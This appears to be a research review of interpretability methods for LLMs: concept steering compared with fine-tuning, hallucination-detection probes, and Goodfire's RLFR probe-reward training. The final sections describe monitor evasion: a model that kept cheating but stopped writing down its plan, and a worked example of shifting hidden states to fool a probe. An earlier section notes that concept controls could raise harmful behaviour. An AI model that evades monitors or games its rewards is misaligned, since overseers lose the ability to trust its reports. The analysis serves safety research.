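Most of this evidence is about the subject or tone of a text. Alignment is harder because it requires a model to do what its developers and users intend, even in situations nobody planned for. A model that never mentions explosives could still flatter its users, hide its mistakes or give careless medical advice.

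The topic of a request is often a poor guide to whether it is harmful. A question about storing household chemicals safely and a question about misusing them would activate many of the same concepts. They differ in purpose, so lowering the chemistry concepts would weaken the good answer along with the bad one. The refusal pattern has a related problem, because a person or another program has to decide which requests should receive it, and that decision is the hard part of the task.

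A concept layer could help more if it had reliable scores for things like deception or an intention to cause harm, and if those scores affected the model's decisions and not just its choice of words. Only eight of the 33,732 concepts in Steerling-8B's list are about alignment, and Guide Labs hasn't reported how well those eight detect or control behaviour.

The results so far are good evidence that concept layers can control broad topics and tone, and weaker evidence that they can reduce harmful answers. The results don't show that editing concepts makes a model more honest or better at judging what a user needs.

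### Editing compared with fine-tuning

Nguyen argues that fine-tuning is expensive and risky because it changes weights throughout the model, so suppressing one behaviour can silently damage others. The two methods have different strengths:

| | Editing a concept | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Someone has to build a model with a concept layer | Works on an ordinary model |
| Cost of one correction | Finding the right concept and strength | Collecting examples, often thousands, and training |
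| Undoing it | Restore the old score | Go back to a saved copy of the weights |
| Typical side effects | Less fluent text, and loss of legitimate uses of the concept | Changes in other behaviour that tests may miss |
| Reach | Concepts that the layer contains and the model uses | Anything that examples can teach, including new skills and formats |

Whether editing saves time over retraining depends on how many corrections a developer expects to make. Training CB-LLM on Yelp took about nine hours, the same as ordinary fine-tuning, plus 1.6 hours to label the concepts. On AG News, training took 2.0 hours, compared with 1.4 for fine-tuning. For a single correction, building the concept layer therefore takes at least as long as fine-tuning, but each later edit needs almost no additional compute. The ParityTransformer requires more compute at the start, with 8 to 14 times as much for training.

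Concept edits are easier to undo than fine-tuning and to combine with other settings. A company could run a single copy of the model with one set of concept scores for children and another for doctors. With fine-tuning, it would need separate weights, or at least separate add-on weights, for each group.

It is less clear which method has worse side effects. Steering lowered the quality of Steerling-8B's writing by 16% in Nguyen's test, and stronger steering would probably lower it further. Guide Labs' benchmark scores show that learning to respond to steering didn't harm the model's general abilities, but they don't measure how well it reasons while a concept is suppressed or amplified.

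Fine-tuning can change more kinds of behaviour than concept editing can. For instance, it can teach a model to ask a follow-up question before giving medical advice, which would be hard to express as a higher or lower concept score. Editing also can't supply a fact the model never learned, which limits how much it can reduce false statements.

There are very few direct comparisons. Guide Labs has compared steering with prompting on the same pretraining checkpoint, and prompting did better overall. Its only comparison with fine-tuning used two different models. A better experiment would fine-tune one copy of a model, edit another, and give both the same harmful and harmless prompts. It would also measure fluency and general ability with the edits switched on. Guide Labs could do this with Steerling-8B, since it has the original model and the means to fine-tune it.

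The evidence so far doesn't support the claim in Guide Labs' original release that concept steering can replace thousands of safety training examples. Guide Labs also still uses fine-tuning in its own product. Plant and Guo (2026), in *Introducing Clarity*, say that the company's platform runs on a version of Steerling-8B fine-tuned to follow instructions. Editing seems more useful for quick or temporary corrections alongside fine-tuning than as a replacement for it.

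### Using the controls to make a model less safe

The same controls can make a model more harmful. One of the four scores in Sun and colleagues' chatbot exists to produce toxic replies. Anyone who can set concept scores freely could raise those linked to harmful behaviour or lower those linked to caution. They wouldn't need the examples or computing power that fine-tuning requires, and readable names would make the relevant scores easier to find.

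How much this matters depends on who can use the controls. A company that runs the model on its own servers can decide which scores its customers may change, and can record the changes. It has no such control over a model with publicly downloadable weights, such as Steerling-8B. A protective edit works only if the software running the model applies it, and users with their own copy can leave it out. They can also remove safety training, but that usually takes further training. A developer who releases weights publicly therefore shouldn't rely on concept edits as the main safeguard.

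## Detecting hallucinations from internal signals

Editing a concept can't give a model a fact it never learned, but a read-out might still show the user that the model is guessing. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, and a user who saw only one would have had no reason to doubt it. A remembered date and a guessed one look the same in the output, but the hidden states behind them may differ, because a hidden state holds much more information than the one word the program picks.

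In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) applied a linear classifier to the hidden states at the exact words of an answer and detected errors better than earlier techniques did. However, Servedio et al. (2025) warn that many studies of truth signals used artificial statements, which may be easier to classify than a model's own mistakes.

### Building a detector and setting its alarm

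Most detectors take four steps to build:

1. The researchers have a model answer many questions.
2. They label each claim in the answers true or false, using known answers or a web search.
3. They train a probe to predict the labels from the hidden states.
4. They choose a threshold, and the program raises an alarm whenever the probe's score is above it.

The simplest common probe is

probability of hallucination = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

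where *w* and *b* are learned and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For example, let *w* = (1, −0.5) and *b* = −1. A hidden state of (2, 1) gives σ(0.5), or 0.62, and a hidden state of (1, 2) gives σ(−1), or 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first raises an alarm.

A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more true claims. Researchers often fix the false alarm rate at 10% of true claims and report recall, the share of false claims that the detector catches. One of the best current detectors for long answers has a recall of about 72% at that setting. Here is what it would do with 1,000 names, dates and other details:

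| Share of details that are false | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 216 | 84 | 70 | 76% |
| 10% | 72 | 28 | 90 | 44% |
| 2% | 14 | 6 | 98 | 13% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows, but in the last one a user would soon learn to ignore it. Error rates do vary this much in *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, where 186 of 200 science answers contained hallucinations, compared with 5 of 200 commonsense answers. Thresholds tuned on subjects with many errors had F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.85 on other such subjects but 0.06 on commonsense. A developer therefore has to set the threshold for the questions that users will ask.

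### Probes for invented names and facts

The detector in the table comes from *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). Earlier work had mostly used short trivia answers, which contain one claim each. A long medical or legal answer mixes true and false details, so labeling the whole answer true or false is of little use. The team wanted a score for each token that a program could show while the model was still writing.

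They started with 2,280 factual prompts from LongFact, an existing set, and wrote about ten times as many new ones, including requests for biographies, citations and accounts of court cases. Llama 3.3 70B and four smaller models wrote the answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out names, dates, places and citations, searched the web for each and labelled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The team counted the last two labels as hallucinations.

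The labels are useful but noisy. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 729 of them (81%), but it also flagged 16% of the details they had left unchanged. The probe may also partly learn to flag details that are obscure but true, because "Insufficient Information" is counted as a hallucination.

The probe reads a layer near the end of the model. Each training label covers several tokens, but in a false "born in 2002", perhaps only the last token, "02", is wrong. So the loss shifts during training towards the highest score in the phrase. If the four tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, the loss on the highest score is −log(0.8), or 0.22. The average loss over all four tokens would be 1.61, and training on it would also push up the score for "born". Guide Labs' loss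 for chunk labels solves much the same problem.

A second version of the probe also trains LoRA adapters, small sets of weights added to the model. The team compared both versions with semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. Semantic entropy would be high if three answers gave different birthdays and zero if they all gave the same one.

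The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each cell gives the AUC (0.5 is guessing) and then the recall at a 10% false alarm rate.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 / 39% | 0.87 / 65% | 0.90 / 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 / 26% | 0.87 / 65% | 0.91 / 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 / 55% | 0.95 / 86% | 0.98 / 95% |
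| MATH (worked problems) | 0.79 / 40% | 0.86 / 69% | 0.88 / 65% |

This is the best evidence so far that hidden states can help find false details in ordinary long answers. The training data included neither the medical prompts nor the mathematical problems, which hardly involve names or dates. The probes' lead is smaller elsewhere, and on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the linear probe did slightly worse than next-token entropy on TriviaQA (0.92 against 0.94) and about as well as semantic entropy on MATH.

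The LoRA version changes the model it monitors, so its accuracy doesn't show what the original model represented. The change can be very small, though. With a penalty on differences from the original model's predictions, the 8-billion-parameter version still had an AUC of 0.89, and its answers were about as good as before.

Probes can also detect hallucinations in text that a different model wrote. Obeso and colleagues had each of their five models read the others' answers, and AUCs were typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe monitored its own model. The reading model had no access to the writer's hidden states, so much of the signal must come from the reader's reaction to a doubtful sentence rather than from what the writer "knows". Larger models were better at detecting hallucinations in other models' answers, as one would expect if the reader's own knowledge matters.

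The team also used the probe to stop answers in progress. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. When the program replaced an answer with "I don't know" after any high score, accuracy on the remaining questions rose. But Obeso and colleagues say that a meaningful cut in hallucinations costs about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical. (A method called RLFR uses probes in a different way, to reward a model during training.)

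The probes are also designed to detect false details, but many errors are false connections between real ones. For example, "Marie Curie discovered penicillin" wrongly links a real person to a real drug. The labelling system sometimes caught such errors by marking a whole phrase, but the method doesn't target them.

### Concepts that appear in noise

A probe can flag a possible hallucination, but it doesn't show why the model might be hallucinating. *From Noise to Narrative* (Suresh, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) looked for reasons by examining which concepts become active when a model's input makes little sense.

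In their most striking experiment, they gave CLIP's image network 1.3 million pictures of random static and trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states at each layer. To find out what the features meant, they looked at which of 50,000 ordinary photographs activated each one most. They called a feature interpretable if the labels of its top 16 photographs were similar enough in meaning. A very large portion of the features were interpretable, even though the autoencoder was trained only on hidden states produced by static.

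That test is fairly easy to pass. CLIP arranges pictures by meaning, so even an arbitrary direction in its hidden states might pick out similar photographs. Steering is a harder test. The researchers added a feature's direction to the hidden states for 32 unrelated photographs, and the feature passed only if the network then gave all 32 the feature's own label. Some features passed, mostly in the early and middle layers. So static activates directions that can change the network's output, although this doesn't mean the network would label static as a dog.

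For text, they shuffled the words of ordinary passages and gave them to Pythia-160m, a small language model. Passages with single words shuffled activated up to 81 more features on average than normal text, while shuffling longer runs of words had less effect. They interpret this as the model imposing structure on confusing input. A simpler possible explanation is that an autoencoder trained on normal text may need more features to describe an unusual hidden state, regardless of what the model is doing with it.

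A third experiment linked internal features to hallucination. Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, summarised 1,006 articles, and another model rated each summary from 0 (faithful to the article) to 1 (hallucinated). The researchers then tried to predict the ratings from the features that were active while Gemma processed each article, before it generated any of the summary. Features from layer 11 accounted for about 27% of the variation in ratings. They also predicted whether a summary's rating was above or below the median with 73% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Features from layer 18 were not useful for predicting the ratings.

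This signal is real but modest. Because it comes from the article alone, it may mostly reflect how hard the article is to summarise. The ratings measure faithfulness to the source article, so a summary that accurately repeated a false claim from it would still score well.

Suresh and colleagues then switched off the ten features that best predicted hallucination. Among the 252 worst summaries, the average hallucination rating fell from 0.91 to 0.72, which is still a bad score. Some of that drop could come from choosing the worst cases, since almost any disturbance might improve a few of them. Mila, the team's institute, announced the work in *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them* as a method to "detect and eliminate hallucinations" that is ready for deployment, but the experiments don't support that claim.

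In a follow-up, *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) use the number of active features to measure how unfamiliar an input is. They trained a small model on simple stories without typing errors. When they put a typo in every word, nearly 30% more features became active. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 5% of the words of exam questions lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active features rose as the typos increased. This measure could help a developer find inputs that a model handles badly. It would help less with a question about Kalai's birthday, because the question is written in ordinary English.

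### Detectors made from sparse autoencoder features

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, built a detector from features that push a model towards a particular wrong answer. They used Gemma 2 9B and an existing autoencoder with 131,072 features. For each feature, they calculated

push towards the error = activation × (*d* · *W*_wrong − *d* · *W*_correct)

where *d* is the feature's direction and the two *W*s are the output weights of the wrong and correct words. If a feature adds 3 to the logit of "Sydney" and 1 to that of "Canberra", its push is 2. The team kept the 100 features with the strongest push and trained a linear probe on them.

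| Detector | HaluEval (familiar data) | TriviaQA (unfamiliar data) |
|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE, 100 features | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| HaloScope, full hidden states | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 100 random features from the same layers | 0.76 | 0.68 |

Choosing the right features matters, as the last row shows, but their advantage over full hidden states almost disappears on new data. Their main benefit may be that a person can inspect them. One feature was most active when the model wrongly answered "1993", and another when it confused pairs such as Tesla and Edison.

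It is less clear that these are features for hallucination. A feature that pushes towards "1993" might just represent that year, and would then be equally active where 1993 was correct. Its strongest examples were all errors, but the team's HaluEval sample contained only 900 correct answers, and probably few of them involved 1993. A detector built from such features would detect errors that appeared in its training data but might miss new ones, which would fit the drop on TriviaQA.

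### Unfamiliar subjects

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested how well hallucination detectors trained on one subject work on others. The detectors used individual neurons that earlier work had linked to hallucination. For each of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained a detector on each of six subjects and tested it on all six. The average AUC was 0.783 on the subject a detector was trained on and 0.563 on the other subjects, which is not much better than guessing.

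The drop is partly due to the choice of tasks. One "subject" was judging whether financial news was positive, and another was finding security flaws in code. A wrong answer on either task is an error but hardly a hallucination, and there is no strong reason to expect it to look like a misremembered fact inside the model.

Transfer between more similar tasks works better. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) reports that probes trained on TriviaQA scored 5 to 16 percentage points lower on two other sets of questions, one of them based on conversations, than probes trained on those sets. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 in AUC when tested on short ones, while probes trained on short answers were about 0.10 behind on long ones. Their probes also did as well on medical answers as on their training prompts,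 perhaps because those prompts covered many subjects.

Orgad and colleagues concluded that truth signals are specific to particular skills and that no universal one may exist. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric reason in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They computed a direction for each type of question by averaging the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers to 50 questions. In two of three small models, the directions for school science, biology and common misconceptions were almost perpendicular, so a score along one gives very little information about scores along the others. The method had an AUC of only 0.69 when used to detect hallucinations. The paper also appears under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so the team may have reconsidered its stronger claims.

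### Confident errors

A more basic problem is that a detector may measure the model's uncertainty rather than whether a statement is false. It will then flag true statements in which the model has low confidence and miss false ones in which it has high confidence.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama and Chicago, which often occur together in text. A model can use that learned association to say correctly that Obama studied in Chicago, or wrongly that he was born there. If it gave a birthplace for the little-known Brenda Johnston, it would be guessing without any learned association to draw on.

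To separate these cases, the researchers gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 short factual prompts. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the person or thing in question and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If they changed more than for the average correct answer, the team called the error associated. If not, they called it unassociated. They then tested how well several signals distinguished each type of error from correct answers:

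| Signal (AUC) | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the final hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The probes detect most guesses but do poorly on associated errors, and the answer's probability doesn't help detect those errors either. Some of the gap between guesses and associated errors exists because the team defined associated errors by a way in which they resemble correct answers, but the errors are still just as hard to detect.

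Associated errors made up 16% of all wrong answers. Their share was higher for well-known subjects, at about 29% in the most popular group. Since people ask about well-known subjects more often, users may encounter a rate closer to 29%. Fine-tuning had the same limitation. Cheang and colleagues trained the model to refuse questions on which it would make an unassociated error. It then refused 82% of new questions of that type, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also refused about 30% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

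These results come from short prompts with a single missing fact, so the proportions may differ in long answers. They still suggest that a detector would probably have caught the invented birthdays for Kalai, but might well miss "The capital of Australia is Sydney" if the model had learned that association strongly enough.

### The "metacognitive" classifier

CLEAR, a method that Tan, Peng and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, combines error detection with a concept bottleneck. Their paper, *Tuning-Free Accountable Intervention for LLM Deployment*, describes it as metacognitive, meaning that the model detects and corrects its own likely mistakes. The paper opens with hallucination in medical diagnosis as its motivation.

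CLEAR splits parts of the backbone into small subnetworks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each concept. The system then uses entropy to measure how evenly the router spread its choice over the experts and how evenly the model spread its prediction for the concept over "positive", "negative" and "unknown". A clustering program divides the cases into confident and unconfident ones. When both measures indicate low confidence, the router adds more experts and the model predicts again. Later in training, the number of experts rises gradually so that the model adapts to using more of them.

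Tests of the method used restaurant reviews, film reviews and student essays. With T5 as the backbone, the score for restaurant concepts rose from 89.63 to 91.25. The score for the overall verdict rose from 81.30 to 82.14 in one table and to 81.80 in another. On film reviews it rose from 80.63 to 80.95, but the test set has only 50 reviews, so one review is worth about two points. Using extra experts on every restaurant review lowered the overall score to 78.81, which suggests that limiting them to uncertain cases matters.

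In all of these tasks, the model picks a label or predicts a grade and never writes a statement that could be false, so the results show a small reduction in classification error and don't measure hallucination. Since CLEAR relies on uncertainty, it would presumably also miss mistakes the model makes confidently.

### What layers on the path have shown

Most of the detectors above read a model's internal signals without being on the path that produces its text. There is almost no evidence about hallucination in text generators that have a concept layer on that path. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Guide Labs appears to have published a hallucination benchmark score for CB-LLM or Steerling-8B, so any claim that these models hallucinate less is untested.

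There is also no obvious reason to expect them to, since their named concepts are mostly topics, which don't separate true statements from false ones. One of Steerling-8B's unknown units might respond to guessing, but somebody would have to find it. A direct test would be to run Obeso and colleagues' prompts through Steerling-8B, label the answers in the same way, and train two probes, one on the concept scores and one on the full hidden state. If the first probe did nearly as well as the second, a person could look up which concepts it used.

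A hallucination detector only needs to read a score, so it gains little from the concept layer being part of the model's computation. This position could even cause harm, because a developer who found a unit for guessing could turn it down. The model might then sound more certain without knowing more, and the warning signal would be gone.

### Checking an answer against similar training text

Steerling-8B could help readers catch confident errors because it can retrieve, for any passage it writes, the training texts most similar to that passage in its own representations, along with their sources. Suppose it writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If the lookup returns an encyclopedia article that names Canberra, the reader can spot the mistake even if no internal signal indicated doubt.

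Similarity can't show which training text an output came from, although Guide Labs introduces this feature with the question "Where is the output coming from?" Thousands of training texts may mention Australia's capital, and the one the lookup returns may not be the one the model learned its answer from. To show that a passage caused a claim, a developer would have to retrain the model without that passage and see whether the claim changed. Retraining for each answer would take far too much computation, and removing one text out of thousands might change nothing anyway.

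Training text that resembles a model's claim doesn't necessarily support it. A search for the closest match always returns something, so an invented birthday for one professor might bring up a real biography of another. A travel article about Sydney could look like support for the false claim that Sydney is Australia's capital. The training text may also be false, in which case the search would return a source that agrees with the error. The reader still has to open the source, check that it makes the same claim and decide whether to trust it.

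## Rewarding a model with its own internal signals

A hallucination detector can warn a user or stop an answer, but it doesn't change how the model writes. Obeso and colleagues found that a model made to abstain whenever their probe fired withheld too many correct answers. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, used similar probes to train the model instead. They call their method Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR).

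In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task and a program gives each one a score, the reward. Gradient steps then make the high-scoring attempts more likely. This works well for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer quickly. Checking a biography takes a web search for almost every claim, which is too slow and expensive to repeat millions of times. Prasad and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict the results of these checks.

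### Training four probes

The model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters. It answered about 20,000 of Obeso and colleagues' prompts four times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out about 5 million claims from the answers and checked each one twice with web search. It found 65.5% supported and 22.9% not supported. For the other 11.6%, there was too little information or the two checks disagreed.

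The team then showed Gemma each false claim, told it that a grader had flagged the claim in a student's answer, and let it maintain, correct or retract the claim. Gemma maintained 39% of the claims, tried to correct 48% and tried to retract 13%. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the mistake, while 69% of the retractions succeeded. Retracting was easier because it only requires the model to withdraw the right detail.

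These labels trained four probes:

| Probe | What it estimates | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Which words form a claim that someone could check | 0.88 |
| Classification | Whether the claim is false | 0.94 |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixes the mistake | 0.88 |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the right detail | 0.88 |

The probes were also well calibrated, so a score of 0.8 corresponded to roughly an 80% chance of being right. Calibration matters for training because the reward is the score itself rather than a yes-or-no judgment.

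These probes are more complex than the linear ones described earlier. The localization probe, for example, is a small four-layer transformer. The probes may therefore have learned some of the task from Gemini's labels, instead of only reading out what Gemma already represented.

### One claim through the pipeline

One of the team's examples is an answer about the actor Grace Kelly. During training, the pipeline would handle it like this:

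1. Gemma writes that the young Kelly staged plays at her family's estate, "Kylemore Manor".
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the answer. The localization probe marks the claim, and the classification probe gives it a score of, say, 0.83. The threshold is 0.7, so the program flags the claim.
3. The model in training writes 32 responses to the flagged claim, choosing each time whether to maintain, correct or retract it.
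4. The original Gemma acts as a judge. It checks that each response is readable, does what it set out to do and refers to something specific.
5. The frozen copy reads the responses, and the correction or retraction probe scores them.
6. The program compares each reward with the average for the group and updates the weights.

An unreadable response gets −0.2 and a vague one gets 0. For the rest, the main rules are:

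reward for a correction = probe score, kept between 0.1 and 0.95

reward for a retraction = 0.65 × (probe score − λ, kept between 0.1 and 0.95)

The number λ is a penalty on retractions. Here are four invented responses to the claim about Kelly, with λ at 0.1:

| Response | Probe score | Reward | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the estate and names her real acting school | 0.90 | 0.90 | +0.52 |
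| Says that it can't confirm any estate of that name | 0.90 | 0.52 | +0.14 |
| Says that something may be wrong | – | 0 | −0.38 |
| Replaces the estate with another invented one | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.28 |

The update makes the first two responses more likely and the last two less likely.

Without the penalty, the model could collect most of its reward by retracting everything. After each step, the program therefore adjusts λ towards a target of 40% retractions:

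new λ = old λ + 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4)

If 60% of the responses are retractions, λ rises by 0.04. The test results show why the team needed this. They give the share of correctly flagged claims that the model resolved with a single response:

| Training steps | Corrected | Retracted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% | 17% |
| 60 | 3% | 50% | 53% |
| 360 | 17% | 36% | 52% |

By step 60, the model had learned to retract claims and had almost stopped making successful corrections. Later training changed the ratio of retractions to corrections, but not the total number of claims resolved. At the end of training, the model still resolved twice as many claims by withdrawing them as by supplying the right fact, which makes sense if it never learned many of those facts.

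### Where the 58% comes from

The finished system inserts the model's response to a flagged claim into the answer. The text breaks off with a phrase such as "actually, let me check that", followed by the correction, and then continues. Prasad and colleagues tested this on 999 new prompts and used Gemini to count the false claims. The full system, which picks the best of 32 responses to each flagged claim, reduced hallucinations by 58%.

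| Source of the reduction | False claims per answer | Share of the original total |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | 100% |
| The trained model makes fewer false claims | −1.8 | −10% |
| Later text improves after inserted corrections | −6.2 | −35% |
| Responses resolve individual claims | −2.2 | −13% |
| Remaining | 7.4 | 42% |

The largest part comes from how corrections affect the text that follows. An early correction stops the model from building on its mistake, and may also make it more careful in general. In the last reduction, the responses resolved about 3.1 false claims per answer but wrongly challenged 0.9 true ones, for a net gain of 2.2.

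The team also tested parts of the system separately:

| System | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 10% |
| Original model, with probes and inserted corrections | 31% |
| Trained model, with probes and corrections kept out of the text | 31% |
| Trained model, with probes and inserted corrections | 57% |
| The same, choosing the best of 32 responses | 58% |

Using the trained weights without the probes gives only the 10% reduction. Running the probes on the original model and inserting that model's own corrections achieved more than half of the full reduction without any reinforcement learning. Training then added about 26 points, and choosing among 32 responses added just over one more.

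Choosing among responses helped the untrained model much more. When the probes picked the best of 256 responses to each claim, its success rate rose from 17% to about 34%. When Gemma graded its own responses from 1 to 10, the rate reached only about 22%. Prasad and colleagues conclude that Gemma's hidden states contain a better ranking than the model can produce when prompted. But the comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's grades, while Gemma had only a written instruction.

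The 10% reduction occurred even though the training rewarded only the responses to flagged claims, not the first drafts. Practising corrections apparently made the model's ordinary writing slightly more accurate. The result also shows that read-outs can be combined with gradient-based training. The probes' outputs determined the rewards, and gradient steps changed the weights. The change is therefore lasting, unlike an edit to a concept score.

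### What else changed

The trained model hallucinated less while saying almost as much as before, making 63.4 checkable claims per answer compared with 63.6. With inserted corrections, the number fell to 59.1, but this drop of 4.5 can't explain the whole improvement because false claims fell by about eight per answer.

Vagueness is harder to rule out. Prasad and colleagues count only claims that Gemini labels "not supported" and leave out those without enough information, so a claim that becomes too vague to check improves the RLFR result. Some successful corrections do replace an invented detail with a general statement. In one medical answer, the model had cited a car crash at a particular motorway exit as an example of what causes blood loss. It corrected this to say that internal bleeding or dehydration can cause low blood volume, which is true and less misleading but also less informative.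 Gemini graded the correction as a complete fix.

After training, the model also gave up almost all the true claims that the probes wrongly flagged, whereas before it had kept about 37% of them. It could still maintain a claim, but it learned not to because the reward rules give points only for corrections and retractions. As a result, the typical answer challenges about one true claim, and the user has no easy way to tell which one.

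Some retractions also go too far. One citation gave the wrong authors and conference for a paper on Soft Actor-Critic, a well-known machine learning algorithm. The model then wrote that it didn't recognise the algorithm at all. In about 3% of answers, a bad correction disrupted the rest of the text. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the model wrote partway through its answer that it knew of no such case, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

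On ten standard benchmarks, the trained model scored about the same as the original:

| Benchmark | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 69.2 | 67.2 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 72.3 | 73.0 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.3 | 27.3 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 83.8 | 83.6 |

The largest change was the two-point drop on MMLU. That test has about 14,000 questions, so the drop is probably not due to chance, although a change in how the model formats its answers could have caused it. Prasad and colleagues measured 23.3 on MATH for the original model, far below the 83.8 that Google reports, so their test setup may have been too poor to detect a loss of mathematical ability.

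Gemini also compared the two models' answers, without inserted corrections, and chose the trained model's 50.9% of the time. Its instructions mentioned accuracy, clarity and completeness, so this was an overall judgment, and the 10% reduction in false claims barely affected it.

Gemini supplied the training labels and also graded the results. If it consistently accepts some kind of bad correction, the probes would learn to reward those corrections and the test would count them as successes. The researchers checked more than 500 labels by hand but don't give an agreement rate. Grades from people or an unrelated model would make the 58% figure more convincing.

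### Is it 90 times cheaper?

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini's searches to reward the model would have cost $344,064 for the first 300 training steps, at 32,768 responses per step and $35 per thousand searches. Scoring the same number of responses with the probes took 12.43 hours on 128 graphics processors and cost about $3,818, roughly one-ninetieth as much.

This leaves out the cost of training the probes to grade. Gemini graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions to train them, which would cost about $23,000 at the same price per search. With that cost included, the first training run is about 13 times cheaper. Later runs that reuse the probes would be closer to 90 times cheaper. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account with the same title, describes the labelling as a one-off expense spread over all later uses of the probes.

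Less expensive rewards help only if they're accurate. In an earlier version of the project, the team used Gemma's own written grades as the reward instead of the probes, and Gemma hallucinated more. They didn't repeat the experiment with the final method because of the expense.

### Could the model learn to fool the probes?

Critics of this kind of training worry that a model will learn to satisfy the read-out without improving, and that developers will then lose a useful monitor. Some people in AI safety call training against a monitor "the most forbidden technique". In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz describes a result from OpenAI that illustrates the risk. OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on a task. The model cheated less at first, but with more training it cheated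 again without writing down the plan.

The probe from the previous section shows how a model could do this. With weights (1, −0.5) and *b* = −1, it gave the hidden state (2, 1) a hallucination probability of 0.62. If training rewards the model for lowering that probability, the model could move its hidden state to (2, 3), which lowers it to 0.38. In the earlier toy vocabulary, "all" has the output weights (1, 0.5) and "of" has (−1, 0.5), so the move adds 1 to both logits and leaves the two words' probabilities unchanged. The model would write the same text, but the probe would no longer flag it as a likely hallucination.

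Goodfire replies that its reward probes read the frozen original model, not the one in training. The frozen copy's hidden states depend only on the text it receives, so if the trained model writes the same false correction, the probe gives the same score. To get a higher score, the trained model has to write something different. The program also never passes gradients through the probes, so the trained model gets only a single number for each response and no direct information about how to change its hidden state.

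This answers the objection about hidden states, but text that scores higher isn't necessarily more accurate. The model could learn a confident style that the probe scores highly even when the content is wrong. In one of the team's examples, a failed correction scored 0.785.

Several of the team's results help to show whether this happened on a large scale:

- Gemini, which had access to the web, found that the share of resolved claims rose from 17% to 52%. The model wasn't merely pleasing the probes, unless it was also fooling Gemini.
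- The reward probes worked equally well on the trained model's own hidden states. When they picked the best of 32 responses, 55% succeeded whether the probes read the trained model or the frozen one.
- The detection probes still caught 61% of false claims in the trained model's ordinary answers, compared with 62% in the original's.

With inserted corrections, however, the probes caught 56% of the trained model's false claims, down from 62% for the original model. That could be an early sign of evasion, or the trained model could have avoided the more obvious errors, leaving ones that were harder to detect.

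A more direct test would compare the probes' average score with Gemini's verdicts throughout training. If the probes predicted an 80% success rate but Gemini accepted only 50% of responses, the model would be exploiting the probes' mistakes. The published calibration results don't show whether this happened, because they come from validation data that the original model produced.

The experiment also ran for only 360 steps. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, says in the interview that the model became incoherent with more training, and the team stopped before they saw it get around the probes. OpenAI's problem had appeared only after long training. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguard might fail under further optimisation.

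The evidence therefore supports Goodfire's reply only for this task and this amount of training, which changed the model's behaviour more readily than it taught the model to evade the probes. But the disappearance of "maintain" shows that a reward can also produce unwanted behaviour without the model evading the probes. The frozen copy doesn't prevent this, because the problem is what the developers chose to reward.

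### Goodfire's plan for intentional design

RLFR is the first published result of a broader programme that Goodfire calls intentional design, which aims to steer a model's training while it is under way instead of waiting to see what the finished model does. McGrath compares this to a control system, which needs a way to observe a process and a way to act on it; interpretability would provide the observations.

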